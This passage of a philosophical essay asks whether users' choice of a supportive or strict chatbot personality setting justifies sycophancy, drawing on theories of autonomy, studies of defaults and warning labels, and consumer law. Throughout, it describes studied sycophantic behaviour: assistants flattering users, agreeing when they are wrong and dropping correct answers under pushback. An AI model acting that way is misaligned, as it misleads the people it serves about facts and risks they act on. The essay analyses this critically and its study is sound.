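The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a detailed version of this idea in his lectures *The Significance of Choice*, starting from the reasons people have for wanting things to depend on their choices. In a restaurant, he wants to choose from the menu mainly because he will then probably get something he likes. Choosing can also express something about the person, which is why he wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself even though she would choose better. And being denied a choice that most adults make for themselves can be insulting.

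The first of these reasons holds only when the person is in a good position to choose. Scanlon's order is a worse guide to what he will enjoy if he is drunk, doesn't know the cuisine or is trying to impress his companions. He may then do better to let a knowledgeable friend order. On her first day, Mara is like a diner who has never tried the cuisine. She could sensibly accept the company's recommended style, and doing so would express her judgement about whom to trust. But if the friend secretly earned a commission on the most expensive dish, the diner would have much less reason to defer to him. This is why the phrase "in its own interest" matters in the second premise.

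Scanlon then considers a town that has to dig up hazardous waste. It puts up fences and signs, sends out warnings and moves the waste when few people are about, but some residents still suffer lung damage:

- One man never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk.
- One woman heard them, ignored them and climbed the fence out of curiosity.
- Another man heard the warnings, forgot about them, and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went past.

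On Scanlon's account, the curious woman has no complaint against the town because it gave her a good opportunity to avoid the danger. He rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, on which she has no complaint because she chose to take the risk and so "laid down her right to complain". The forgetful man also had a good opportunity to avoid the danger, so he has no complaint either, although he never decided to risk anything. The town may also have done all it reasonably could for the man who heard nothing, but it didn't give him control over what happened.

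If Scanlon is right, the first premise is too strong. A user who read a clear explanation of each style and then forgot it could be in the forgetful man's position, even if her setting no longer reflects anything she thinks. *Responsibility and the value of choice* similarly argues that it isn't quite right to treat voluntariness as depending only on what someone knew and intended.

But this defence of the company holds only if users made their choice under the right conditions. Scanlon thinks we overlook those conditions because the choice comes last and is easier to notice. People know they often choose badly, so they have reason to care about which choices a situation makes likely, as well as which it makes available. Scanlon counts limits on police entrapment among the safeguards that make punishment fair, because they make bad choices less likely. The town's fences did the same, whereas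 a company that steers users toward a setting because it is profitable makes them more likely to choose it whether or not it is good for them.

It is harder to say how good the conditions have to be. Scanlon objects to holding people to choices they made under extremely unfavourable conditions that others could easily have improved. A loaded sign-up question is easy to fix, but it is hardly an extremely unfavourable condition, and an over-encouraging assistant is a less serious harm than lung damage. But a company can't tell at sign-up which users will later ask whether to leave a job or a marriage, so the conditions presumably have to be good enough for those users too.

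People also differ in how well they can use the same opportunity. Scanlon mostly judges opportunities by their value to people with ordinary foresight and self-control. *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* argues that we should also ask how well placed a particular person is, given her dispositions, to get the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. A menu that works for most people may not help much if someone is so anxious that she would choose the most reassuring option however the menu was presented.

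A better first premise would be that a selection justifies a setting to a user only if the company gave her a reasonably good opportunity to choose by her own judgement. Mara would then not need to have thought hard about her setting, but the company would have to do more. This premise also covers people on the default, who made no selection that steering could influence but may or may not have had a fair chance to make one.

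### Whether she would have chosen it anyway

Steering comes in degrees, although the second premise implies it is all or nothing. Putting the supportive style first may sway a few undecided people, while making the strict style hard to find could determine the choice of nearly everyone who doesn't look for it. Many people on a supportive setting would have picked it even without steering, since most participants in the unlabelled comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic assistant.

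In the invented sign-up test, flow A put 400,000 of a million users on the supportive setting, and flow B put 550,000 there. If flow B only ever moved people toward that setting, 400,000 of its 550,000 supportive users would have ended up there under flow A as well. But flow A may have steered people too, since it also had to list the options in some order. If the company instead compared flow B with a third flow that put only 300,000 people on the supportive setting, the number who "would have chosen it anyway" would drop by 100,000 without anyone changing their mind. The company therefore has to say which conditions it means by "anyway", and it can't tell from these totals whether Mara is among the people it moved.

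Suppose it could establish that she would have chosen the supportive style on a fair screen. Philosophers discuss whether a choice someone would have made can stand in for one they did make, which they call hypothetical consent. In a standard example, a doctor gives an unconscious patient a needed blood transfusion because the patient would surely have agreed. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two objections to this kind of reasoning.

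The first objection to relying on hypothetical consent is that consent justifies something only if someone actually gives it. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add no justification of its own. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that is already a reason to save her. Similarly, if Mara would have picked the supportive style because her manager criticises her all day, the company could cite that criticism directly as a reason for the setting. It would then be arguing that the setting suits her, not that she chose it.

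Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter, depending on why we wanted consent. Sometimes we want it because people should be able to live by their own deep commitments, a concern he calls nonalienation. In those cases, what someone would have said matters more when it reflects such a commitment. He compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion, one because he is afraid of needles and the other because she is a committed Christian Scientist. Treating the first seems fine, since he may see his fear as something to overcome, but treating the second goes against who she takes herself to be.

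Mara's wish for reassurance could be like either of these. She may believe that people do their best work when others encourage them, and try to live that way herself. Or she may reach for praise when she is nervous and wish she didn't. If the company could show that she would have picked the supportive style, that would count for more in the first case than in the second.

The other concern is sovereignty, which means having the last word on a matter that is yours to decide. Enoch imagines asking for the salt and having his daughter refuse to pass it because she is worried about his health. Her refusal doesn't threaten his deep commitments, but the salt in his dinner is up to him. Pointing to what he would have decided under better conditions doesn't justify her refusal. Enoch makes the same point about politics, where a government could follow everyone's deepest commitments and still be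 a dictatorship.

The usual defence of autonomy settings is that a company shouldn't settle a disputed question on Mara's behalf. So the fact that she would have chosen the same setting without being steered can show that the steering did her little harm, but it can't replace her choice.

Unlike the unconscious patient, Mara did tap the button, which helps the company's case. But it also matters why she tapped it. Suppose a voter hears a lie about one candidate on her way to the polls and votes for the other. If she had already decided and the lie played no part, the vote is as much hers as it was before. If the lie moved her, it doesn't seem enough that she would have voted the same way for some other reason. Similarly, if Mara had good reasons for wanting a supportive assistant and acted on them, the loaded question did nothing to her choice. But if she tapped "supportive" only because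 the alternative was "critical", she didn't act on the good reasons she might have had on a fairer screen.

### Whether being able to switch back is enough

A company can also point out that Mara can change her setting at any time. This is a serious reply, especially to the revised first premise, because an opportunity to choose is worth more if it stays open after sign-up. That opportunity is less useful to people who never think about their settings. The reply also depends on Mara's judgement still being independent of the product, which it might not be after months of agreeable conversations.

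Philosophers have studied a related problem, adaptive preferences. In Jon Elster's example, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that this undermines autonomy but finds a gap in his explanation. Elster never manages to define autonomy, and treats it as whatever is left after removing desires formed in suspect ways. He therefore can't use it to explain why the way the fox's desires changed is suspect.

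Mara's case differs somewhat from the fox's because she could get the strict style by changing a setting, while he stops wanting something he can't have. A closer match to the fox would be a Copilot user who loses access to Real Talk and then decides that being challenged was never much use. Mara's taste would change through use, as a taste for coffee does, and there is nothing wrong with that in general.

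Colburn's account helps separate the innocent cases from the troubling ones. He thinks the problem is covert influence, where the thing that explains someone's preference would no longer explain it if she knew about it. He borrows the example of a cosmetics brand that sells by linking itself to buyers' unconscious desire for adventure. If the advertisement openly asked whether you had a sense of adventure and should therefore buy this make-up, it would be laughable. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

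Suppose that after three months Mara says she likes her assistant because it is fair, when in fact it agrees with her and she has come to mistake agreement for fairness. If understanding this would end her preference, the influence is covert and the preference isn't fully hers. If she would still prefer the assistant because she enjoys being agreed with, the preference is hers. Now suppose instead that she had decided to get used to criticism, switched to the strict style and gradually come to like it. Colburn would call that character planning, which can support autonomy because she knows what she is doing and why.

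John Christman offers another test, which looks at how a desire developed. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues that it isn't enough for someone's desires to fit together well, because thorough brainwashing could produce a perfectly coherent set. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. Put in terms of Mara's desire to keep the supportive style, they are roughly these:

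1. She didn't resist the desire as she watched it develop, or wouldn't have resisted if she had been watching.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection accounts for this lack of resistance.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Mara wasn't watching, so the first condition depends on how she would have reacted if she had been. She would have seen herself tap a button in a hurry, enjoy the result for a few months, and begin to find ordinary criticism harsh. Some people would mind this and others wouldn't. The second condition is harder to meet with a flattering assistant, because if it keeps telling her that her judgement is sound, she may become less inclined to question it.

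Whether assistants change people's tastes in this way is unknown. The three-week study didn't measure whether people came to want more agreement. Christman's test could also miss the people whose tastes have been changed most deeply. The philosopher Paul Benson raised this problem about oppressive standards of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he argued that a woman can absorb these standards so deeply that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had seen it happening. If flattery ever shaped a user's tastes that deeply, they too might see it happening and approve.

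Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, proposes a narrower test, under which adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has helped to cause them. On that view, a taste for agreement that Mara picked up from months of use would be suspect only if the company had wronged her in producing it. Users' ability to switch back would then be a good reply only if the company had treated them fairly, for instance by not burying the alternative.

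### How much steering there really is

The third premise is about real products, and the support for it is uneven. Experiments have shown that defaults and obstructive screens in other products can change what people choose, but no published experiment has shown that an assistant's sign-up screen or personality menu pushes people toward a low-challenge setting.

Haste and inertia plausibly push users toward one autonomy setting, as they do with choices elsewhere. But a particular menu could push users the other way, or so few may open it that its wording hardly matters. No public figures show what users saw when they picked their current setting, or how many would pick it again.

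So the general claim that menus corrupt users' choices goes beyond the evidence. It is safer to say that if a company's screens steer users in its own interest, the resulting selections don't justify the settings. When a company cites a user's choice in its own defence, it seems fair to expect it to show whether its screens steered users this way, because it designed them and holds the test results. If it hasn't published those results, that is a reason not to accept the choice as a justification, but it doesn't establish that any particular user's choice was corrupt.

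### Judging the choice requires an account of autonomy

The corruption argument has its own problem, because deciding whether a selection expresses Mara's judgement requires some idea of what makes a judgement hers. Philosophers disagree about that, and the setting was supposed to spare the company from taking sides. If the company checks her selection against a procedural account, it has taken a side. If it lets her pick the account instead, it needs some way to tell whether that choice was her own, and the same problem recurs with each further choice.

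Some theories of autonomy face a similar regress. They hold that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the regress as a standard objection to this view. Manipulation or oppression could have shaped her reflection too, so she would need to reflect on that reflection, and so on without end.

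Three versions of Mara's story bring out how much depends on the account. In all of them, she ends up on the supportive style:

- **Unsteered.** She reads a fair description of each style, tries them all, and picks the supportive one because she gets plenty of criticism at work.
- **Steered and welcome.** She taps the first option on a loaded screen. A year later, she learns how the screen worked and what the style leaves out, thinks it over, and is glad to have it.
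- **Steered and regretted.** She taps the same option on the same screen. When she finds out, she is annoyed, and wishes the assistant had questioned her savings plan.

Among procedural accounts of autonomy, Harry Frankfurt's requires that a person wholeheartedly identify with her desire, meaning roughly that she wants to have it and to act on it. Gerald Dworkin's requires that she be able to reflect on her desires and accept or change them, free from influences such as hypnosis that subvert her reflection. Christman adds conditions on how she came to have the desire.

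The substantive accounts include values in the definition of autonomy. In his later work, Benson holds that an autonomous person must regard herself as fit to answer for what she does. Natalie Stoljar argues that even this requirement may be too weak, because someone can confidently defend a demeaning norm that she has absorbed.

On Catriona Mackenzie's relational account, Mara must see herself as having the authority to speak for herself, and people can sustain that attitude only if others recognise that authority. Oshana's *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998) rejects theories based only on what goes on in a person's head. Her later work requires a person to have real power over the important matters in their life.

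These philosophers weren't writing about chatbots, and another reader might apply their views differently, but the answers to whether the selection was Mara's own would look something like this:

| Account | Unsteered | Steered and welcome | Steered and regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Perhaps at first, but not once she regrets it |
| Dworkin | Yes | Only if the screen didn't subvert her reflection | Only if the screen didn't subvert her reflection |
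| Christman | Yes | Yes, if nothing inhibited her reflection | No |
| Benson | Yes, if she feels fit to answer for it | The same | The same |
| Stoljar | Yes, unless a demeaning norm lies behind it | The same | The same |
| Mackenzie | Yes, if others recognise her authority | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Oshana | Yes, if she has real control | The same | The same |

The unsteered choice is acceptable on all of these views, given an ordinary background. The views differ most over the steered choice that Mara later welcomes, which is where a company would most like their support. For Frankfurt and Christman, her own attitude toward the choice can make it count. For Dworkin, it matters how the screen affected her thinking at the time. On a view like Mackenzie's, a company that steers her may be failing to treat her as someone who can speak for herself, and her being glad later doesn't change that.

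Benson, Stoljar and Oshana give the same answer in every column because the settings screen isn't their main concern. Even the Mara who chose carefully and without steering might have picked the supportive style because she had absorbed the idea that women can't take criticism. Stoljar would object to that choice however fair the menu was. Oshana would ask who controls the setting afterwards. If the company can withdraw it at any time, Mara has limited power even with a fair menu, although one tone setting may matter too little to affect her autonomy as a whole.

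Philosophers show no sign of settling this soon. Khader (2020) notes that feminist theorists don't share intuitions even about the central cases. Some think a woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission can be autonomous, while others think any theory that allows this must be wrong.

Judging each choice by the account the user picked would stop the regress, but it would also let manipulated choices pass. If Mara chose a setting based on a procedural account, we would check whether she chose it in a way that account approves of. The encyclopedia's survey of feminist work describes a standard objection to Frankfurt in which a hypnotist implants a desire along with the wholehearted endorsement of it. The hypnotist could also implant a wholehearted endorsement of Frankfurt's theory, and the victim would then pass by the standard the hypnotist had given her.

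### A minimum that most accounts share

A company could instead look for a condition that most of the accounts share. An obvious candidate is that nobody deceived Mara about what the setting does or obstructed her in choosing another. Deception undermines the reflection that procedural accounts rely on, obstruction takes away some of the control that Oshana cares about, and both fail to properly recognise a person's authority to decide. This resembles what political philosophers call an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons.

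The consensus isn't perfect, because Frankfurt's account looks at the structure of Mara's desires and not at where they came from, so it doesn't strictly rule out deception. Many philosophers see that as a fault in the account. Christman also observes that for any way of forming choices that a critic condemns, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. Mara, for example, might ask the company to surprise her and not explain what it picked. The condition therefore needs an exception for people who have asked not to know, provided they weren't deceived or obstructed in making that request. This adds only one step and doesn't restart the regress.

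The larger limitation is that the shared condition can only rule choices out. If the company told Mara that a style affects only tone when it also makes the assistant agree with her more, or if it reset her choice every morning, she would have grounds for complaint under most of the accounts. We could then reject the selection without deciding which account is right. If the company did neither, it has met a condition that is necessary under most of the accounts but not sufficient under several of them. We would still have to decide which account is right, so the regress would continue.

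A company might reply that nobody can reasonably ask for more than a minimal standard of autonomy, and some philosophers do define autonomy this way. Uma Narayan, writing about women who accept restrictive religious customs, proposes treating a normal adult's choice as autonomous if she has no serious impairment and nobody literally coerced her. But Narayan wanted to limit when the state may interfere with people's choices. It doesn't follow that a company can use the same standard to dismiss a complaint from someone whose choice it influenced.

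The minimum also misses much of the steering most likely to occur. Putting a supportive option at the top of a list or setting a visible default deceives nobody and blocks nothing. Scanlon's standard is more useful for these designs because it depends on whether the company gave people a reasonably good opportunity to choose, which can be judged without a complete theory of autonomy. The standard isn't entirely neutral, because people disagree about how much a particular choice matters. Scanlon notes that some drivers resent even a seat belt warning buzzer, while he considers the loss of freedom trivial. Still, people who disagree about autonomy could probably agree that a screen that works mainly because users don't read it gives them a poor opportunity to choose.

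### Whether the argument disguises disapproval

An opponent of paternalism will suspect that "corrupt" here just means "bad", and that people who dislike flattering assistants are using the corruption argument as a respectable way to discount the choices of those who enjoy them. The suspicion has some basis, since few people worry about whether steering explains a preference for short answers. Many supporters of GPT-4o also said clearly what they valued about it, and telling them that they had only been conditioned to want it would be condescending and, in some cases, false.

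Substantive and relational accounts are especially open to this charge. Humphries (2025) reports in *Defending Relational Autonomy* that critics often think relational accounts such as Oshana's are distinctively vulnerable to paternalist objections. If we build enough values into the definition of autonomy, we can always declare that people who want the wrong things aren't really choosing. Procedural theorists leave those values out partly for this reason, so that people can choose wrongly and still be choosing autonomously.

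Scanlon gives a useful account of when restricting people for their own good is likely to seem justified:

- The choice tends to lead to a very serious loss.
- The circumstances make choosing a poor protection against that loss.
- People lose little self-expression if they can't choose.
- The tendency to choose badly is so common that the restriction doesn't brand any group as inferior.

A ban on low-challenge settings would do poorly on these conditions. The measured harms to ordinary users are modest, so the first condition fails for most people, though perhaps not for someone in a mental health crisis. Steering could satisfy the second, because it makes users' choices protect them less. The third is doubtful for people who treat an assistant as a companion and have shaped it with care. On the fourth, users disagree about whether choosing affirmation is a mistake, and Scanlon thinks paternalism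 causes the most resentment in such disputes.

The corruption argument concludes that a company can't use a steered choice to answer a user's complaint. One can accept this and still oppose any restriction on what people may choose. Enoch criticises John Stuart Mill for conflating two such questions in a far more serious case. Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state shouldn't forcibly intervene, because the women involved had entered into it voluntarily. Enoch isn't sure that Mill was wrong about intervention, but objects that Mill took "voluntary" to settle the matter without asking what conditions had shaped the women's consent.

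A critic of flattering settings can test whether she objects to steering or to flattery by imagining that Mara, without being steered, tries every style, understands what each leaves out, and picks the supportive one again. If the critic still calls the choice corrupt, she objects to flattery. She may have good reasons, but she should state them openly rather than rely on the corruption argument, because Mara's choice counts by that argument's own standard.

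The objection is strongest when the steered Mara welcomes her setting. She now knows how the screen worked and what the style leaves out, and she wants to keep the setting. Continuing to tell her that the choice isn't really hers would be disrespectful and, on several accounts, mistaken. Her informed decision to keep the setting is a choice in its own right, and the company can rely on it from that day on, but not for the year before. If the assistant raised no objection to a bad lease in March and Mara decided to keep the setting in June, she can still complain about the lease.

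## Designs and rules that could protect the choice

A company that wants to rely on its users' settings has to give them a reasonably good opportunity to choose. Defaults, loaded labels and having to guess on the first day each undermine that opportunity in a different way, so one change to the product is unlikely to be enough. Much of the evidence about possible remedies again comes from outside AI assistants, including from a pension plan and a Twitter feed.

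### Requiring a choice with nothing preselected

A company could have no default. On her first day, Mara would see the available styles and have to pick one before she could start. The company could then no longer assume that people were satisfied just because they never opened a menu.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied this approach at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. The company then replaced the form with a phone number, and anyone who didn't call stayed out. After three months, 69% of the employees given the form had joined, compared with 41% of those given the phone number. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

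The company hadn't planned an experiment, and it changed other features of the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues think most of those changes made joining more attractive, so the form's real effect may have been larger than it appeared. On average, people who had to decide quickly picked savings rates close to those that similar employees under the phone system reached after 30 months, which suggests they didn't decide carelessly.

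Forcing a choice had a much smaller effect in the search-engine experiment. Many of the new employees presumably wanted to save but kept putting it off, while Google's users already had an opinion about Bing. Requiring a choice helps people who procrastinate, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about the options.

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of when requiring people to choose is better than giving them a default. In the model, leaving a default takes time, so it can be sensible to wait for a less busy day, but people who give too much weight to today's effort wait too long. Requiring people to choose works best when many of them procrastinate in this way and they want very different things. A default works better when the people setting it know more about what suits users than the users do.

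New users know very little about an assistant's styles, which is an argument for a default. But the planner in the model wants the best outcome for everyone. A company that gains from return visits may pick a default that serves its own interests, even if it knows what suits its users. An active choice is therefore more attractive for assistants than the model alone would suggest, as long as the company doesn't steer users through the wording or order of the options.

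### Trying each version before choosing

An app could avoid describing the options by letting Mara put her own question to several unlabelled versions and pick the one she prefers. Ibrahim and colleagues used this procedure in their three-way comparison, with only three short exchanges per assistant. Participants showed no detectable tendency to choose the version they used first, so order may matter less once people have tried the options.

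Most of them still chose the sycophantic assistant. A company could therefore adopt this design in good faith and still see most of its users choose a flattering setting. Someone who objects only to steering should accept that result, because a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a particular outcome. That result isn't certain, though, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy than an ordinary chatbot offered.

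A short trial can also miss the behaviour that matters most. Naveed and Fain told their most sycophantic assistant to move toward the user's view whenever the user pushed back. Mara wouldn't discover this if she never disagreed with it. A better trial might ask her to dispute an answer she knows is correct, then show her which versions abandon it. Nobody appears to have tested whether seeing this changes people's choices.

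### Labels that state what a setting changes

A company could print test results beside each style. With invented numbers, a label might read, "Friendly corrected 60 of 100 false statements in our tests, and Candid corrected 80." Mara could then see any loss of accuracy that comes with warmth and decide whether she minded.

The test results would have to cover combinations of settings. In the interviews for *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people who had adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders wanted to see the combined effect, perhaps as a title such as "Blunt Expert". A ChatGPT user who picks Candid and then turns up the warmth has the same difficulty seeing how the two settings combine. A title alone could make the option sound better than it is, so it would need the test results next to it.

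Labels may change what people think of an assistant more than they protect people from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no banner, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

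The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The table gives the effects of the two stronger warnings, in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
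| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who read the warnings trusted the chatbot less but felt just as understood by it, and the warnings didn't reliably change their view of the conflict. A small benefit remains possible, because the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were in the right extend slightly beyond 0.15, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect they cared about.

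These participants couldn't switch to another assistant, so the measure closest to a choice of setting is their likelihood of returning, which fell slightly. A label might therefore help Mara decide against a flattering style, even if it does little once she is using one. It could also backfire, since Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning may give people a false sense of understanding the system. People also tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves.

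### Settings that last, and a second look

A setting should last until the user changes it, as the Amsterdam court required of Meta's feed choice. Joshi and colleagues recommend that chatbots offer reversible choices and easy opt-outs. Both measures protect a considered choice, but a lasting setting also keeps a hasty one in place.

A setting can also keep its name while its behaviour changes. If a company puts a new model behind "Friendly" and the new model agrees with users more, Mara no longer gets the behaviour she chose, even though her setting hasn't changed. Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies announce changes to data policies in simple language and give users time to adjust their settings. A company could do the same when a style's test results change noticeably.

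Asking users again after a few weeks would let them choose with experience they lacked on the first day. The app could take two of Mara's past questions, show her how another style would have answered them, and ask which style she wants from now on, with neither preselected. It should ask users of every style, so that the question doesn't push people in one direction, and ask rarely enough to avoid nagging. The search-engine experiment gives this idea some support, since trying Bing changed some people's minds.

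But by then, an agreeable assistant may have gained influence over the user. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the neutral or challenging one. Mara might reject the stricter style in week six because she has come to trust the friendly one. Showing her a mistake that the friendly assistant didn't point out would help more than asking whether she is happy with that assistant.

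### Controls that reassure more than they control

All these designs give users more control, but people can feel more in control than they are. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings for social media feeds, including some that worked randomly. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls did anything. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often held themselves responsible, even if the control was random. A user whose assistant praises a bad plan might similarly blame herself for picking the wrong style.

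*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller placebo effect than the earlier study. In the experiment, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, others had an identical-looking slider that shuffled them, and the rest had a button or no control. Hsu and colleagues estimated that a control added about 0.13 points to satisfaction on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in the earlier study. Only about three in ten people with a slider used it.

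*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* describes 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made them feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it really did improve their chances. So a settings menu won't necessarily give people a false sense of control.

Real control can still lead people to take more risks. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein told students that a new campus website would publish profiles based on their survey answers. One group learned that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The lottery halved the chance of exposure but left students with less control over it. Students in the lottery group answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% for those whose profiles were certain to appear.

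In another of their experiments, some students could tick a single box to let the researchers publish their answers about behaviour such as stealing and drug use, and all of them did. Some of these students could also choose whether to publish their gender, age and country of birth. They all agreed, although such details make a person easier to identify. Brandimarte and colleagues think that control over releasing information distracts people from their lack of control over what others do with it. They don't claim that the students revealed too much, because there is no objective standard for that.

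Nobody seems to have tested whether tone settings have a similar effect. If they do, Mara might stop checking her assistant's figures or asking her friends because she has set it to Candid. A company could reduce that risk by measuring what each control changes and removing those that change nothing.

### What companies promise, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made public commitments about engagement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points to a section on the company's intention to optimise responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time on the site benefits users. The commitment also concerns the model's responses, so a team could honour it and still keep the sign-up screen that brought the most people back.

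Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. It also explains that commercial success pays for Anthropic's research and gives the company more influence over policy and the industry. Anthropic therefore has its own reasons to want people to come back. In *Claude's new constitution*, the post announcing the document, the company conceded that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

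Outsiders can check some of this by questioning the models and comparing the answers with the published rules. In OpenAI's own version of such a test, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. But outsiders can't learn from these tests why a company chose a particular default or sign-up question. To verify that, they would need the company's internal records.

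One useful rule would forbid teams from using return rates to choose sign-up flows and defaults. In the invented sign-up test, the team could not then favor flow B for its 6,000 extra returning users. It could instead ask a sample of users the next day what their setting does, and keep the flow whose users answered correctly more often. The team could still use return rates to find crashes and slow pages.

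Excluding a few susceptible users from the figures probably wouldn't be enough, because Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic answers across scenarios and personal traits. The rule has drawbacks, because return rates also help show whether a product is useful. Other measures of approval can favour flattery too, as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings did. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest that the pressure the rule guards against may be weak for some tasks.

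Companies could also publish the share of users on each setting, separating those who never changed the default, those who chose at sign-up and those who switched later. A single total would mislead because it depends so heavily on the default. Even the detailed figures wouldn't explain why people chose as they did, and a company might use them to steer new users by telling them that most people pick Friendly.

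An outside audit could measure steering more directly. The company would show 10,000 randomly chosen new users a plainly worded screen with the options in random order, and show everyone else the normal screen. The standard error of the first group's result would be about 0.5 percentage points, so an auditor could easily detect if the normal screen led 3 percentage points more users to choose the supportive style. No screen is perfectly neutral, so the auditor should try several reasonable wordings. If small differences in wording changed many users' choices, the company would have little basis for calling any of the results its users' considered choice.

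### What the law would reach

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

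A sign-up question that favours flattery would probably fall outside this ban. A fixed question on a welcome screen may not count as a technique of the AI system, although an assistant that talked Mara out of changing its settings would come closer to counting as one. Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. The small drop in social satisfaction in the three-week study hardly seems significant in this sense. A regulator would have a better case if a flattering setting had worsened someone's delusions, but it would still have to connect the harm to the sign-up question that led the person to that setting.

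The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could reach further. The Commission wants it to update consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the act doesn't yet bind any company. It could cover a loaded sign-up question if the final version protects choices that cost consumers no money and doesn't require proof of serious harm.

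That would depart from how the law usually treats dark patterns. Joshi and colleagues explain that legal definitions focus on practices that get people to give up money, data or something else of value, while design researchers also count gradual psychological harm. A question about tone doesn't directly take anything of value from Mara. Existing consumer law might be more useful against a false label, such as when a company says a style changes only the "vibe" but knows it also reduces accuracy.

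American state laws on companion chatbots mostly address other dangers. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell people that they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires break reminders and other protections for minors. A New York law, in force since November 2025, requires similar notices and procedures for suicidal users. Neither law regulates how an app asks people what tone they want. In the warning-label experiment, the plain AI notice had no detectable effect on how people responded to flattery.

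New York legislators have also considered S9051B, a bill to stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Regulators might count a flattering setting as one of those features. The bill would not protect Mara, because she is an adult.

### A minimum of candour that no setting removes

A company could instead limit what any setting can do. Under every setting, the assistant would have to correct a false belief the user was about to act on and mention a serious risk at least once. Mara's friendly assistant could still call the bakery a lovely idea, but if her savings would run out after four months, it would have to tell her so before helping with the resignation letter.

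Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings did little to reduce the influence of flattery, and concluded that companies also need to improve the models' behaviour. Such changes would protect people who never open a menu or read a label. They suggest that an assistant could present several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think before it validates their view. Neither approach requires a harsh tone.

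Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, made a similar point in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She said an assistant can tell people things that are hard to hear without being mean, and described this as a way of caring for them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved further from their first leaning when the chatbot raised a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. They found no evidence that flattery made critical information easier to accept, so an assistant may not need to flatter Mara before telling her about the savings.

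The objection is that requiring a minimum of candour takes back part of the user's choice. Suppose Mara has compared every style, understood what the supportive one leaves out and chosen it anyway. The company would still overrule her in some conversations, even though it offered the settings to let her decide. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined Reddit discussions and found that people facing trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation as emotional support. A correction may not help someone who is writing about a bereavement.

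An assistant might also wrongly treat an unusual but well-researched plan as a mistake, and no setting would let the user turn off its objections. Askell herself said that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic", and a broad duty to challenge users could easily become paternalistic.

These objections are much weaker against a narrow minimum that covers facts and serious risks and leaves tone, opinions and values to the user. Telling Mara how long her savings will last gives her information she needs for an informed decision and leaves her to judge whether the bakery is worth it. People with quite different ideas of autonomy could accept that. A rule that the assistant must also urge her to consult her friends would be more controversial, because it relies more on a relational account of autonomy. OpenAI already has a rule of this kind in its section on respecting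 real-world ties, so companies do set minimums, and the disagreement is mainly about how much they should cover.

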